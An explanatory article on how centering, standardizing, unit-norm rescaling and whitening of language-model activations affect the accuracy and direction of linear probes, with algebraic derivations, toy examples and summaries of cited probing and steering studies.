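# Centering, standardizing and whitening activations before fitting linear probes

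## What a linear probe is and five ways to prepare its input

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network, to test whether those activations encode some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the harmfulness of a request. The network stays frozen. Researchers began using linear probes in the mid-2010s to study what networks represent, and more recently they have also used them to monitor language models with little compute.

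Before fitting a probe to recorded activations, a researcher can leave the vectors as they are, subtract their mean, put every dimension on the same scale, give every vector the same length, or remove the correlations between dimensions. This choice may affect the probe's accuracy, the direction in activation space that the probe returns, or both. Two probes can classify equally well and still point in different directions, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret the direction or add it to the activations to steer the model.

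### Activations, probes and scores

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. One layer's activations form a vector h with d entries, or dimensions. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers usually record the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream is a running sum that starts as the embedding of a token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds its output to it. Each token has its own residual stream vector.

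The probe computes a score, w·h + b. The weight vector w has one entry per dimension, b is a single offset, and for two classes the sign of the score gives the prediction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the validation error of their probes fell from 99% on the input pixels to 31% after the last block. No layer adds information about the image, so the pixels already contained all the information in the last block's output. The error fell because a linear classifier could use more of that information after the last block, and a probe measures only how much a linear classifier can use.

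For example, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built a detector for harmful requests. The data were 450 prompts from XSTest, in which 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts use the same alarming words (e.g. killing a Python process and killing a person). For each prompt, Tsatsos took the residual stream after one layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens, which gives 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Tsatsos then standardized each number over the training prompts and fit a penalized logistic regression to the safe and unsafe labels. The test prompts were of types absent from the training set.

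Held-out examples are essential because a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training prompts can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly, even random ones. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (Tsatsos writes AUC), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A badly placed offset b can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy without changing its AUROC, because adding a constant to every score keeps the ranking the same.

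Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the classifier and the probing dataset as well as on the model and its training data, and that a high score establishes a correlation but doesn't show that the model uses the property. Researchers have also taken low scores as evidence that a property is absent, which is risky if preparing the same activations differently would have raised the score.

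### The five inputs

As an example, the activation vectors h₁ = (90, 1), h₂ = (100, 5) and h₃ = (110, 3) have mean μ = (100, 3). Their standard deviation σ is 8.16 in dimension 1 and 1.63 in dimension 2. The length of a vector h, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Input | Formula | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | h | (90, 1) | (100, 5) | (110, 3) |
| Centered | h − μ | (−10, −2) | (0, 2) | (10, 0) |
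| Standardized | (hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ for each dimension j | (−1.22, −1.22) | (0, 1.22) | (1.22, 0) |
| Unit-norm | h / ‖h‖ | (0.9999, 0.0111) | (0.9988, 0.0499) | (0.9996, 0.0273) |
| Whitened | W(h − μ), where WΣWᵀ = I | (−1.16, −0.81) | (−0.12, 1.41) | (1.28, −0.60) |

Centering shifts the points so that their mean is at the origin, without changing the distances between them. Standardization also rescales each dimension, which does change the distances. Dimension 1 varied five times as much as dimension 2 before standardization, and the two vary equally afterwards.

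People call both standardization and unit-norm rescaling "normalization", but they are different operations. In a table with a row per example and a column per dimension, standardization uses the mean and standard deviation of each column, while unit-norm rescaling uses the length of each row. Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, apply z-scoring, another name for standardization, to each feature and rescale each word vector to unit length.

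All the transformations except unit-norm rescaling need a dataset, and the choice of dataset is part of the method. Sajjad and colleagues computed means and standard deviations over all the words in their data. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) computes them only over the answer options in the examples used for fitting, and standardizes because a few very large dimensions would otherwise dominate the dot product. The same statistics are then reused wherever the probe is applied. When Tsatsos moved a probe from a base model to its successor, Tsatsos kept the base model's means and standard deviations unchanged.

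In the table's unit-norm row, the three vectors nearly coincide because the raw vectors all point almost exactly along dimension 1. The vectors h₁ and h₃ are the farthest apart in raw coordinates but the closest after rescaling. Centering first would instead have given (−0.98, −0.20), (0, 1) and (1, 0). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is one paper that centers first. It then divides each activation by its length and stores the length so that the step can be undone. Without the stored length, rescaling can't be reversed, whereas centering and standardization lose no information as long as every dimension varies.

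Standardization is also the only one of the five that depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the activations would preserve the lengths of the centered, unit-norm and whitened vectors and the angles between them, but standardization would rescale along different directions and produce a differently shaped cloud of points. In theory, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. In practice, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that they are not arbitrary, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that normalizes its updates separately for each dimension. So there is some reason to treat single dimensions as meaningful units, though only as a side effect of training.

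### Covariance and whitening

Standardization equalizes the variances but leaves the correlations between dimensions in place. Whitening also removes the correlations. It starts from the covariance matrix Σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the average over examples of (hᵢ − μᵢ)(hⱼ − μⱼ). The diagonal entries are the variances, and the others are covariances, which measure how pairs of dimensions vary together. For the three vectors above, Σ has the rows (66.7, 6.7) and (6.7, 2.7), so the correlation between the two dimensions is 0.5.

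A whitening matrix W is any matrix for which WΣWᵀ = I, the identity matrix, so the transformed dimensions have variance 1 and no correlation. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes the activations geometrically as a round cloud of points that some matrix A has stretched and tilted. Then Σ = AAᵀ, and W is the inverse of A.

The whitening matrix W is not unique, because a round cloud stays round when rotated. If W whitens the data and Q is a rotation, then QW whitens them too, since QWΣWᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ = I. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write every whitening matrix as W = QΣ^(−1/2), where Q may also include a reflection. The common forms differ only in Q. The eigendecomposition of Σ is UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of Σ (the axes of the data cloud) and the diagonal entries of Λ are the eigenvalues (the variances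 along those axes).

- ZCA whitening, short for zero-phase components analysis, uses W = Σ^(−1/2) = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. It turns the data onto their axes, rescales, and turns them back. Kessy and colleagues prove that among all whitening transformations this one keeps the result closest, in mean squared distance, to the centered original.
- PCA whitening, after principal component analysis, uses W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and omits the turn back. Its output dimensions come in order of how much of the original variance they carry.
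- Cholesky whitening factors the inverse covariance as Σ⁻¹ = LLᵀ, with L lower triangular, and uses W = Lᵀ.

The table shows the ZCA version, in which h₃ becomes (1.28, −0.60). PCA whitening gives (1.21, −0.73) and Cholesky whitening gives (1.41, 0). All three methods give h₃ the same length and the same distances to the other two points. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) tests all three on sentence embeddings, plus versions of ZCA and PCA whitening that standardize the data first.

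The toy example also shows a weakness of whitening. The three whitened points form an equilateral triangle, as would any three points that didn't start on a line. With d + 1 examples in d dimensions, whitening always makes the points equally far apart, which erases whatever arrangement they had. With fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so whitening can't be computed. This is the case for the 450 XSTest prompts, whose covariance matrix has rank at most 449 in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

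The usual fix is to add a small constant ε to every eigenvalue, giving W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which *Isotropy Matters* (2024) calls soft-ZCA. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds such a constant even with 200,000 activations to estimate from, and sets it to one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. As ε grows, the rescaling becomes the same in every direction, and the output approaches plain centering up to an overall factor. A paper that reports "whitened" activations without giving ε has therefore not fully specified its method.

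### Outlier dimensions, LayerNorm and RMSNorm

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than those of other coordinates across many inputs. Papers define the term differently. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) requires a variance at least five times the average. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) requires a median value among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer, and *BERT Busters* (2021) uses unusual LayerNorm weights instead of activations. These differences matter when preparing a probe's input. A dimension with values near 500 on every input is an outlier by size but not by variance, and centering moves its values close to zero. A dimension that varies between −500 and 500 still has large values after centering, and only standardization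 or whitening brings it to a scale similar to the others.

Macocco and colleagues distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations, which are even more extreme but occur only at particular tokens, such as punctuation marks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Transformers also rescale their own activations. LayerNorm takes one token's vector, subtracts the average of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 2 uses RMSNorm. Both methods work along the rows of the table, so apart from the learned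 gains they resemble unit-norm rescaling rather than standardization.

A linear probe can account for every operation in LayerNorm except the division by the token's own standard deviation. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) splits LayerNorm into its four operations for probes that compare pairs of tokens. Subtracting the average and multiplying by the gains are linear maps that are the same for every token, so the probe's weights can absorb them. The shift cancels between the two tokens, and in an ordinary probe the offset b absorbs it. The division differs from token to token, so no fixed linear map can reproduce it.

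### Five ways to fit the probe

The mean difference, sometimes called a mass-mean probe, is w = m₁ − m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the two classes. It needs no optimization. Tsatsos used it to choose a layer before fitting the main probe, and the same vector can serve as a steering direction.

The Fisher discriminant corrects that vector for the spread of the data: w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where S is the within-class covariance, computed from each example's deviation from its own class mean. It gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary widely. The method has to invert S, so, like whitening, it has trouble when there are too few examples.

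Least squares fits w and b by minimizing the sum of (w·h + b − y)² over the training examples, where y is the label coded as a number. It also works for properties that are already numeric, such as a date or a position.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The L2 penalty adds λ‖w‖² to this objective, which favors short weight vectors. The researcher sets λ. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, instead uses a constant C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Tsatsos kept the default, C = 1.

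Gradient descent with early stopping starts from small weights, improves them step by step, and stops when performance on a separate validation set no longer improves. Alain and Bengio fitted their probes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this way, using 10,000 validation images. A short run cannot build up large weights, so early stopping acts much like an L2 penalty. Both limit the size of the weights, and the size each weight needs to be depends on the scale of its input, so preparing the input can affect accuracy.

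## When preparation changes a probe's accuracy: the algebra

Centering, standardizing or whitening the activations can change many of a probe's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, under some fitting methods, but leaves every prediction exactly the same under others. This assumes that every example, including the held-out ones, gets the same transformation.

### Where preparation makes no difference

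Centering, standardization and whitening are all affine maps (linear maps plus a shift) of the form x = A(h − μ). The matrix A is the identity for centering, a diagonal matrix with entries 1/σⱼ for standardization, and W for whitening. The map is invertible if A is. Standardization is therefore invertible if every dimension varies, and whitening if the covariance matrix has full rank.

A probe on the prepared input computes a score v·x + c. Substituting x gives

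v·A(h − μ) + c = (Aᵀv)·h + c − (Aᵀv)·μ.

A probe with weights v and offset c on the prepared input A(x − μ) gives each example the same score as a probe on raw activations with weights w = Aᵀv and offset b = c − w·μ. Conversely, any raw probe w has a counterpart v = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w on the prepared input. For standardization, w has the entries vⱼ/σⱼ, and *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to convert its probes back to raw coordinates. With the means (100, 3) and standard deviations (8.16, 1.63) of the earlier toy data, the standardized probe v = (1, 2), c = 0.5 corresponds to w = (0.1225, 1.2247), b = −15.42. Both probes score the point (100, 5) at 2.95.

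An invertible affine map therefore can't change whether data are linearly separable, i.e. whether some probe puts all the positive examples on one side of its boundary and all the negative ones on the other. If a probe does this on the raw data, its counterpart does it on the transformed data. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They fit probes to six small models that process images and text, to see whether the activations linearly encode concepts such as the presence of a pedestrian. They standardized because the variances differed a lot between layers, and noted that this could not affect separability since their probes had an offset. But separability only concerns whether a separating probe exists, and the probe that a particular method finds may still be better on one version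 of the data than on the other.

For least squares and unpenalized logistic regression, the fitted probe is the same too. Both methods minimize a sum of losses, and each loss depends only on an example's score and label. Raw and prepared inputs allow the same scores, so the lowest possible loss is the same for both. If only one probe reaches it, the best raw probe and the best prepared probe must be counterparts, so they give the same score to every input, including held-out ones. For least squares, the optimum is unique when the training activations have a full-rank covariance matrix, which requires at least d + 1 examples. For logistic regression, the classes must also overlap, since otherwise there is no finite optimum. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) states the result for least squares and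 whitening with more examples than dimensions.

The Fisher discriminant is invariant because it corrects for the covariance. Write Δ for the mean difference m₁ − m₀ in raw coordinates. On the prepared input, the mean difference is AΔ and the within-class covariance is ASAᵀ. The discriminant is therefore

v = (ASAᵀ)⁻¹AΔ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹S⁻¹Δ,

and converting it to raw coordinates gives Aᵀv = S⁻¹Δ, the Fisher discriminant of the raw activations.

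The plain mean difference does not correct for the preparation. On the prepared input it is AΔ, which is AᵀAΔ in raw coordinates. Standardization therefore divides each entry of Δ by the variance of that dimension, and whitening multiplies Δ by Σ⁻¹, so both can change which examples score highest. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, write the Fisher discriminant as the mean difference between classes after whitening with the within-class covariance.

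### Centering and the intercept

For centering, A is the identity, so w = v and only the offset changes, by w·μ. An unpenalized intercept absorbs this change. Because the weight vector also keeps its length, centering does not change the optimum even with an L2 penalty on the weights.

Without an intercept, the probe's boundary has to pass through the origin, and centering moves the origin to the middle of the data. Suppose the activations have a single dimension, with the value 99 for all negative examples and 101 for all positive ones. On raw activations, 99w and 101w have the same sign for any w, so the probe gets one class entirely wrong. After centering, the values are −1 and 1, and w = 1 classifies everything correctly. The AUROC is 1 in both cases. With several dimensions, a missing intercept can also distort the weights, which makes the ranking of examples worse.

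Penalizing the intercept has a similar but milder effect. In the same example, w = 1 requires an offset of −100 on raw activations, so the penalty on the intercept is 10,000 times the penalty on the weight. After centering, the offset is zero and adds no penalty. Whether the intercept is penalized depends on the software. Scikit-learn's liblinear solver penalizes it, but Gao and colleagues do not.

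### The L2 penalty depends on the units

With an L2 penalty, the objective no longer depends on the scores alone. Two counterpart probes give the same scores but generally have weight vectors of different lengths. For standardized inputs, vⱼ = σⱼwⱼ, so the penalty is

λ‖v‖² = λ Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ².

Fitting on standardized inputs is therefore the same as fitting on raw inputs with each squared weight in the penalty multiplied by that dimension's variance. For whitened inputs, v = (Wᵀ)⁻¹w and WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, so the penalty becomes λwᵀΣw, which is λ times the variance of the probe's score over the dataset. This penalty doesn't depend on the choice of whitening matrix, so ZCA, PCA and Cholesky whitening all give the same penalized probe.

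The units of the activations can strongly affect the penalty on a probe's weights. If three dimensions have standard deviations of 100, 1 and 0.01, they need weights of 0.01, 1 and 100 respectively to contribute one unit of score per standard deviation.

| Standard deviation | Raw weight | Squared weight on raw inputs | Squared weight on standardized inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
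| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

On raw inputs, the same contribution costs 100 million times more in the last dimension than in the first. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive what this does to the fitted weights in penalized least squares, also known as ridge regression. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and there is no noise, the penalized weight is the following fraction of the unpenalized one:

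nσⱼ² / (nσⱼ² + λsⱼ²),

where n is the number of examples and sⱼ is the number by which the researcher divided dimension j. With n = λ = 100 and raw inputs (sⱼ = 1), the three dimensions keep 99.99%, 50% and 0.01% of their weights. With standardized inputs (sⱼ = σⱼ), each keeps 50%.

On raw inputs, a penalized probe makes little use of dimensions with low variance. This improves accuracy if those dimensions contain mainly noise and reduces it if they encode the property. The algebra doesn't determine which is true for a given layer. Changing λ doesn't remove the imbalance between dimensions, because it scales the penalty on all of them by the same factor. Gao and colleagues standardize so that a few high-variance coordinates don't dominate the choice of λ. Larsson and Wallin point out that one can instead leave the inputs unchanged and give each weight its own penalty, which is equivalent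 for ridge regression.

The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the activations, which differs greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average within-class variance per dimension is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The same λ on raw activations is therefore at least 400,000 times stronger relative to the data in the Llama model. A researcher who compares raw with standardized inputs at one fixed λ is mostly comparing two penalty strengths, so a fair comparison requires tuning λ separately for each input.

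Tuning λ can still improve accuracy after standardizing. Gao and colleagues fitted standardized logistic probes across six language models and six datasets, both with λ chosen on validation data and with λ fixed at one divided by the number of training examples. For their objective, this fixed value is equivalent to scikit-learn's default of C = 1. The tuned probes were 3.5 percentage points more accurate, averaged over layers.

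As the penalty λ grows, a logistic probe's direction approaches the mean difference of its inputs, because the loss falls fastest in that direction when the weights are very small. Preparation therefore affects strongly penalized probes the same way it affects the mean difference. When λ is small relative to the amount of data and the classes overlap, the probe approaches the unpenalized optimum and preparation stops mattering.

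### Gradient descent with a limited number of steps

Even without a penalty, preparation can change a probe's accuracy if training stops before reaching the optimum. For least squares on centered inputs, gradient descent updates the weight along each eigenvector of Σ independently. If the loss is half the average squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue e by 1 − ηe, where η is the learning rate. A weight that starts at zero therefore reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − ηe)ᵗ of its optimum after t steps.

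The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue e shrinks only if the learning rate η is below 2/e. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how long training takes. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. At a learning rate of one over the largest eigenvalue, it is roughly the number of steps needed for the error in the slowest direction to fall by 63%.

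The table shows how much of its optimal weight each of two uncorrelated dimensions reaches within 1,000 steps. Their standard deviations are 100 and 1, so the eigenvalues are 10,000 and 1.

| Learning rate | Raw, standard deviation 100 | Raw, standard deviation 1 | Standardized, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | diverges | 100% | 100% |

At the lower rate, the raw probe has fully fitted the high-variance dimension but barely fitted the low-variance one. The standardized probe is equally undertrained in both, which changes the size of its scores but not their ranking. At the higher rate, the standardized probe converges but the raw probe diverges. No rate works well for the raw inputs, because any rate below the stability limit of 0.0002 leaves the weight on the low-variance dimension under 19% of its optimum.

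Centering matters here as well, even with a free intercept. If one dimension has mean 100 and standard deviation 1, its weight and the intercept affect the probe's output in almost the same way, so gradient descent takes very long to separate their effects. The relevant matrix contains the average products of the two inputs, the activation and the constant 1. Its rows are (10,001, 100) and (100, 1), and its eigenvalues are about 10,002 and 0.0001. Centering reduces its condition number from about 100 million to 1.

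Adam reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. It moves every weight at a similar speed regardless of the variance of its input, but on raw inputs the weights have to travel very different distances, to 0.01, 1 and 100 in the three-dimensional example above. Adam also can't compensate for correlations between dimensions. Theodoridis and colleagues used a variant of Adam on standardized inputs and still tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5, keeping the one that did best on validation data. The invariance results don't apply if scikit-learn's default solver for logistic regression, which isn't plain gradient descent, stops before it converges. Its default limit is 100 iterations.

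Slow training in low-variance directions can also help. If these directions contain mostly noise, stopping early keeps the noise out of the probe, while on whitened inputs the probe learns signal and noise at the same speed. Wadia and colleagues tested this with linear models on CIFAR-10 images. The inputs were the 512 outputs of a convolutional network with random weights, so the setup resembles a linear probe on an untrained network. They stopped training at the lowest validation error. The models converged faster on whitened inputs, but their best test accuracy was always worse than on unwhitened ones. This result may not carry over to a language model with outlier dimensions, where the directions of highest variance may have little to do with the probed property.

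### More dimensions than examples

The conditions for invariance fail when a probe has thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred examples, as language-model probes often do. For n examples in general position in d dimensions, with n ≤ d + 1, the equations w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ have a solution for any labels yᵢ, so the training data are linearly separable.

When the classes are linearly separable, unpenalized logistic regression has no finite optimum. As Gao and colleagues explain, multiplying a separating w and b by larger and larger factors brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it. Infinitely many directions separate the classes, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that some generalize well and others do not. The fitting procedure determines which one a researcher gets.

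Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Sadeghi and Becker note that a logistic probe with an L2 penalty also approaches a maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. Formally, the maximum-margin probe has the smallest ‖w‖² among probes that satisfy yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example, where each label yᵢ is −1 or 1.

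The margin is a distance, so it depends on the units. On standardized inputs, the probe instead minimizes Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ², the same expression as in the L2 penalty. So if the data are separable, the result depends on the units even without the penalty.

Suppose we train a maximum-margin probe on two examples, a positive one at (10, 1) and a negative one at (−10, −1). The boundary is halfway between them and perpendicular to the line that connects them, so the raw probe's score is proportional to 10h₁ + h₂. The coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, so standardization turns the two points into (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The standardized probe's score is proportional to x₁ + x₂, which is h₁/10 + h₂ in raw coordinates. Both probes classify the training examples perfectly. But a new example at (−5, 3) scores −47 with the raw probe and 2.5 with the standardized one, so they assign it to different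 classes, and we can't tell from the training data which is right.

In practice, gradient descent rarely gets close to the maximum-margin direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives its convergence rate as 1/log(t) after t steps. At this rate, halving the distance to that direction requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. If the weights start at zero and the classes are the same size, the first step is exactly along the mean difference. A probe that stops after a few hundred steps is therefore somewhere between the mean difference and the maximum-margin direction, both of which depend on the units.

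Centering leaves the maximum-margin probe unchanged if the intercept b doesn't count toward the norm being minimized. But gradient descent usually trains b as the weight on a constant input of 1. This adds b² to the squared norm that gradient descent implicitly minimizes, so centering can change the resulting probe.

### Whitening with too few examples

Standardization needs only one variance per dimension, but whitening needs the whole covariance matrix. With 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the activations for 450 prompts contain only 1.8 million numbers.

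Even with more examples than dimensions, the covariance estimate can be poor in low-variance directions. Suppose the activations have a true variance of 1 in every direction, and a researcher estimates the covariance of 4,096 dimensions from 8,192 examples. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, the estimated eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening divides by their square roots, so it multiplies the direction with the lowest estimate by 3.4. That low estimate is an accident of the training sample, so new examples still have a variance of 1 in that direction, and whitening gives them a standard deviation of 3.4 instead of 1. As the number of examples falls toward the number of dimensions, the lowest estimates approach zero and the amplification grows without limit.

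An unpenalized least-squares probe isn't affected, because its weights compensate for any invertible matrix, even a badly estimated one. The mean difference and penalized probes don't compensate, so the amplified noise ends up in their scores. The Fisher discriminant has the same problem whether or not the researcher whitens first. Chen and Tang cite a 2004 proof by Bickel and Levina that, in high dimensions, a Fisher discriminant with a pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse when the matrix has none) can do as badly as random guessing. A rule that ignores the correlations between dimensions typically does better. This favors standardizing over whitening when examples are scarce, even if the dimensions are clearly correlated.

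With no more examples than dimensions, whitening makes the training examples equally far apart, as it did with the three points of the toy data. Put the examples into the columns of a matrix X and write its singular value decomposition as X = PDQᵀ. Since Σ has no inverse here, whitening can rescale only the directions in which the examples vary. Up to an overall factor, it replaces the singular values in D by 1, which gives PQᵀ. If the n examples are linearly independent, the matrix of dot products between them becomes

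(PQᵀ)ᵀ(PQᵀ) = QPᵀPQᵀ = QQᵀ = I.

Every example now has length 1, and every pair is perpendicular and √2 apart. Wadia and colleagues derive this without centering. Centering first changes the dot products slightly, but every distance is still √2.

By symmetry, the maximum-margin probe on such points is the difference between their class means. It can still generalize, but only because new examples have different dot products with the training examples.

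Even this disappears if the researcher computes the whitening matrix from the training and test examples together and the combined set has no more examples than dimensions. Every test example is then equally far from every training example, so they all get the same score, even though the whitening doesn't use the labels. In experiments by Wadia and colleagues, linear models and three-layer networks performed at chance level in this situation. Whitening with the training examples alone gave results above chance but still worse than no whitening. For the three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a gap of 20% remained at the largest dataset size, where the examples outnumbered the dimensions by about ten to one. Wadia and colleagues expect the effect to be minimal only when there are far more examples than dimensions.

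### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance by a mixture

(1 − γ)Σ + γτI,

where τ is the average variance per dimension and γ is between 0 and 1. Up to an overall factor, this is the same as adding soft-ZCA's constant ε, with γ = 0 for ordinary whitening and γ = 1 for plain centering. In the example with 8,192 examples, γ = 0.5 raises the lowest eigenvalue from 0.09 to 0.54, and the largest amplification falls from 3.4 to 1.4.

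Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect of shrinkage on the Fisher discriminant in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted probes to detect true answers to questions and positive reviews, always with fewer examples than dimensions. Held-out AUROC was highest near γ = 0.5, at 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference (γ = 1) reached only 0.60 to 0.89. So the covariance contained useful information despite the small samples.

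As γ approaches 0, their probe approaches the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to all within-class variation. All training examples of a class have the same score along this direction. The classes appear perfectly separated only because there were too few examples to show any variation there.

Wadia and colleagues found something similar with second-order optimization, which for linear least squares is equivalent to gradient descent on whitened inputs. In their experiments with a convolutional network, the unregularized second-order method generalized worse than gradient descent, but a mixture like the one above did better than gradient descent with a mixing value around 0.5. Chen and Tang instead keep the few largest eigenvalues and replace all the others with their average. This suits data in which a few directions have most of the variance, and it avoids relying on thousands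 of small eigenvalues that can't be estimated individually from the data.

Shrinkage, however, makes the Fisher discriminant depend on the units. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance has a different effect before and after standardization, because the same constant can be negligible for a dimension with variance 10,000 and overwhelming for one with variance 0.0001. A shrunken Fisher discriminant can give different predictions on raw and standardized activations, even though the exact discriminant gives the same predictions on both.

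### Unit-norm rescaling is not affine

Unit-norm rescaling is not an affine map, because it does not always send the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) already have length 1 and do not move, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) moves to about (0.71, 0.71). None of the invariance results therefore apply, and rescaling can change the predictions under every fitting method, including unpenalized least squares with plenty of data.

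Rescaling activations to unit length can change whether the data are separable. If the classes differ only in length, like (1, 0) and (2, 0), they become identical and no probe can separate them. Rescaling can also make inseparable data separable. For example, no line separates positive examples at (0.1, 0.1) and (2, 2) from negative ones at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because (0.5, 0.5) lies both between the two positives and between the two negatives. After rescaling, both positives are at (0.71, 0.71), and the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.2 separates them from the negatives.

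If all the vectors have about the same length, rescaling is close to dividing them all by one constant. That is an affine change, so it does no harm to an unpenalized optimum, but it can greatly strengthen an L2 penalty. The residual stream vectors that Sadeghi and Becker read from Gemma-3-12B have a length of about 40,000. Once the vectors are divided by that length, a probe needs weights 40,000 times as large to produce the same scores, and at the same λ the penalty is 1.6 billion times as large.

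### Fitting methods compared

The table compares predictions from each kind of prepared input with predictions from raw activations. The comparisons hold when the intercept is free and unpenalized, and standardization and whitening are invertible. If there are too few examples for the covariance matrix to be invertible, whitening can change the predictions of every method that still works.

| Fitting method | Centered | Standardized | Whitened | Unit-norm |
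|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Fisher discriminant, invertible covariance | same | same | same | can change |
| Fisher discriminant with shrinkage | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Least squares, no penalty, unique optimum | same | same | same | can change |
| Logistic regression, no penalty, overlapping classes | same | same | same | can change |
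| Least squares or logistic regression with L2 penalty | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Maximum margin, separable classes | same | can change | can change | can change |
| Gradient descent stopped before convergence | can change | can change | can change | can change |

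## Which direction each preparation returns: the algebra

The effect of each preparation on the mean difference takes a line or two of algebra to derive. Most other linear probes return either the mean difference or a version of it corrected for the covariance.

### Centering and the common offset

Centering subtracts the same vector μ from both class means, so the difference between them keeps its direction and length: (m₁ − μ) − (m₀ − μ) = m₁ − m₀.

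Centering does change the mean of a single class. Researchers may want to steer a model with this mean when they have examples of a behavior, such as a collection of fantasy stories, but no natural opposite. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope et al., 2023) represents each activation as αf + b + v, where f is the direction of the behavior, α is its strength, b is an offset shared by all of the model's activations, and v is noise. Averaging removes the noise but not the offset. Suppose that b = (100, 0, 0) and that two genres have the means (100, 5, 0) and (100, 0, 5). The cosine between these means is 0.998. Subtracting b leaves the parts that distinguish the genres, (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), which are perpendicular.

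Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and listed the five tokens that had the largest dot product with each average. Without centering, all three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the mean over a sample of training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". They also steered GPT-J-6B with the average activation on examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centering raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, and centering did not help at every layer.

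The result depends on which mean one subtracts. If the dataset consists of the two classes alone, with a share π of positive examples, then μ = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀ and

m₁ − μ = (1 − π)(m₁ − m₀).

The centered mean of one class is then a shorter version of the mean difference. When μ comes from general text, as in these steering experiments, the same subtraction gives the mean difference between the target examples and general text. That vector also includes anything else that distinguishes the two, such as format or topic.

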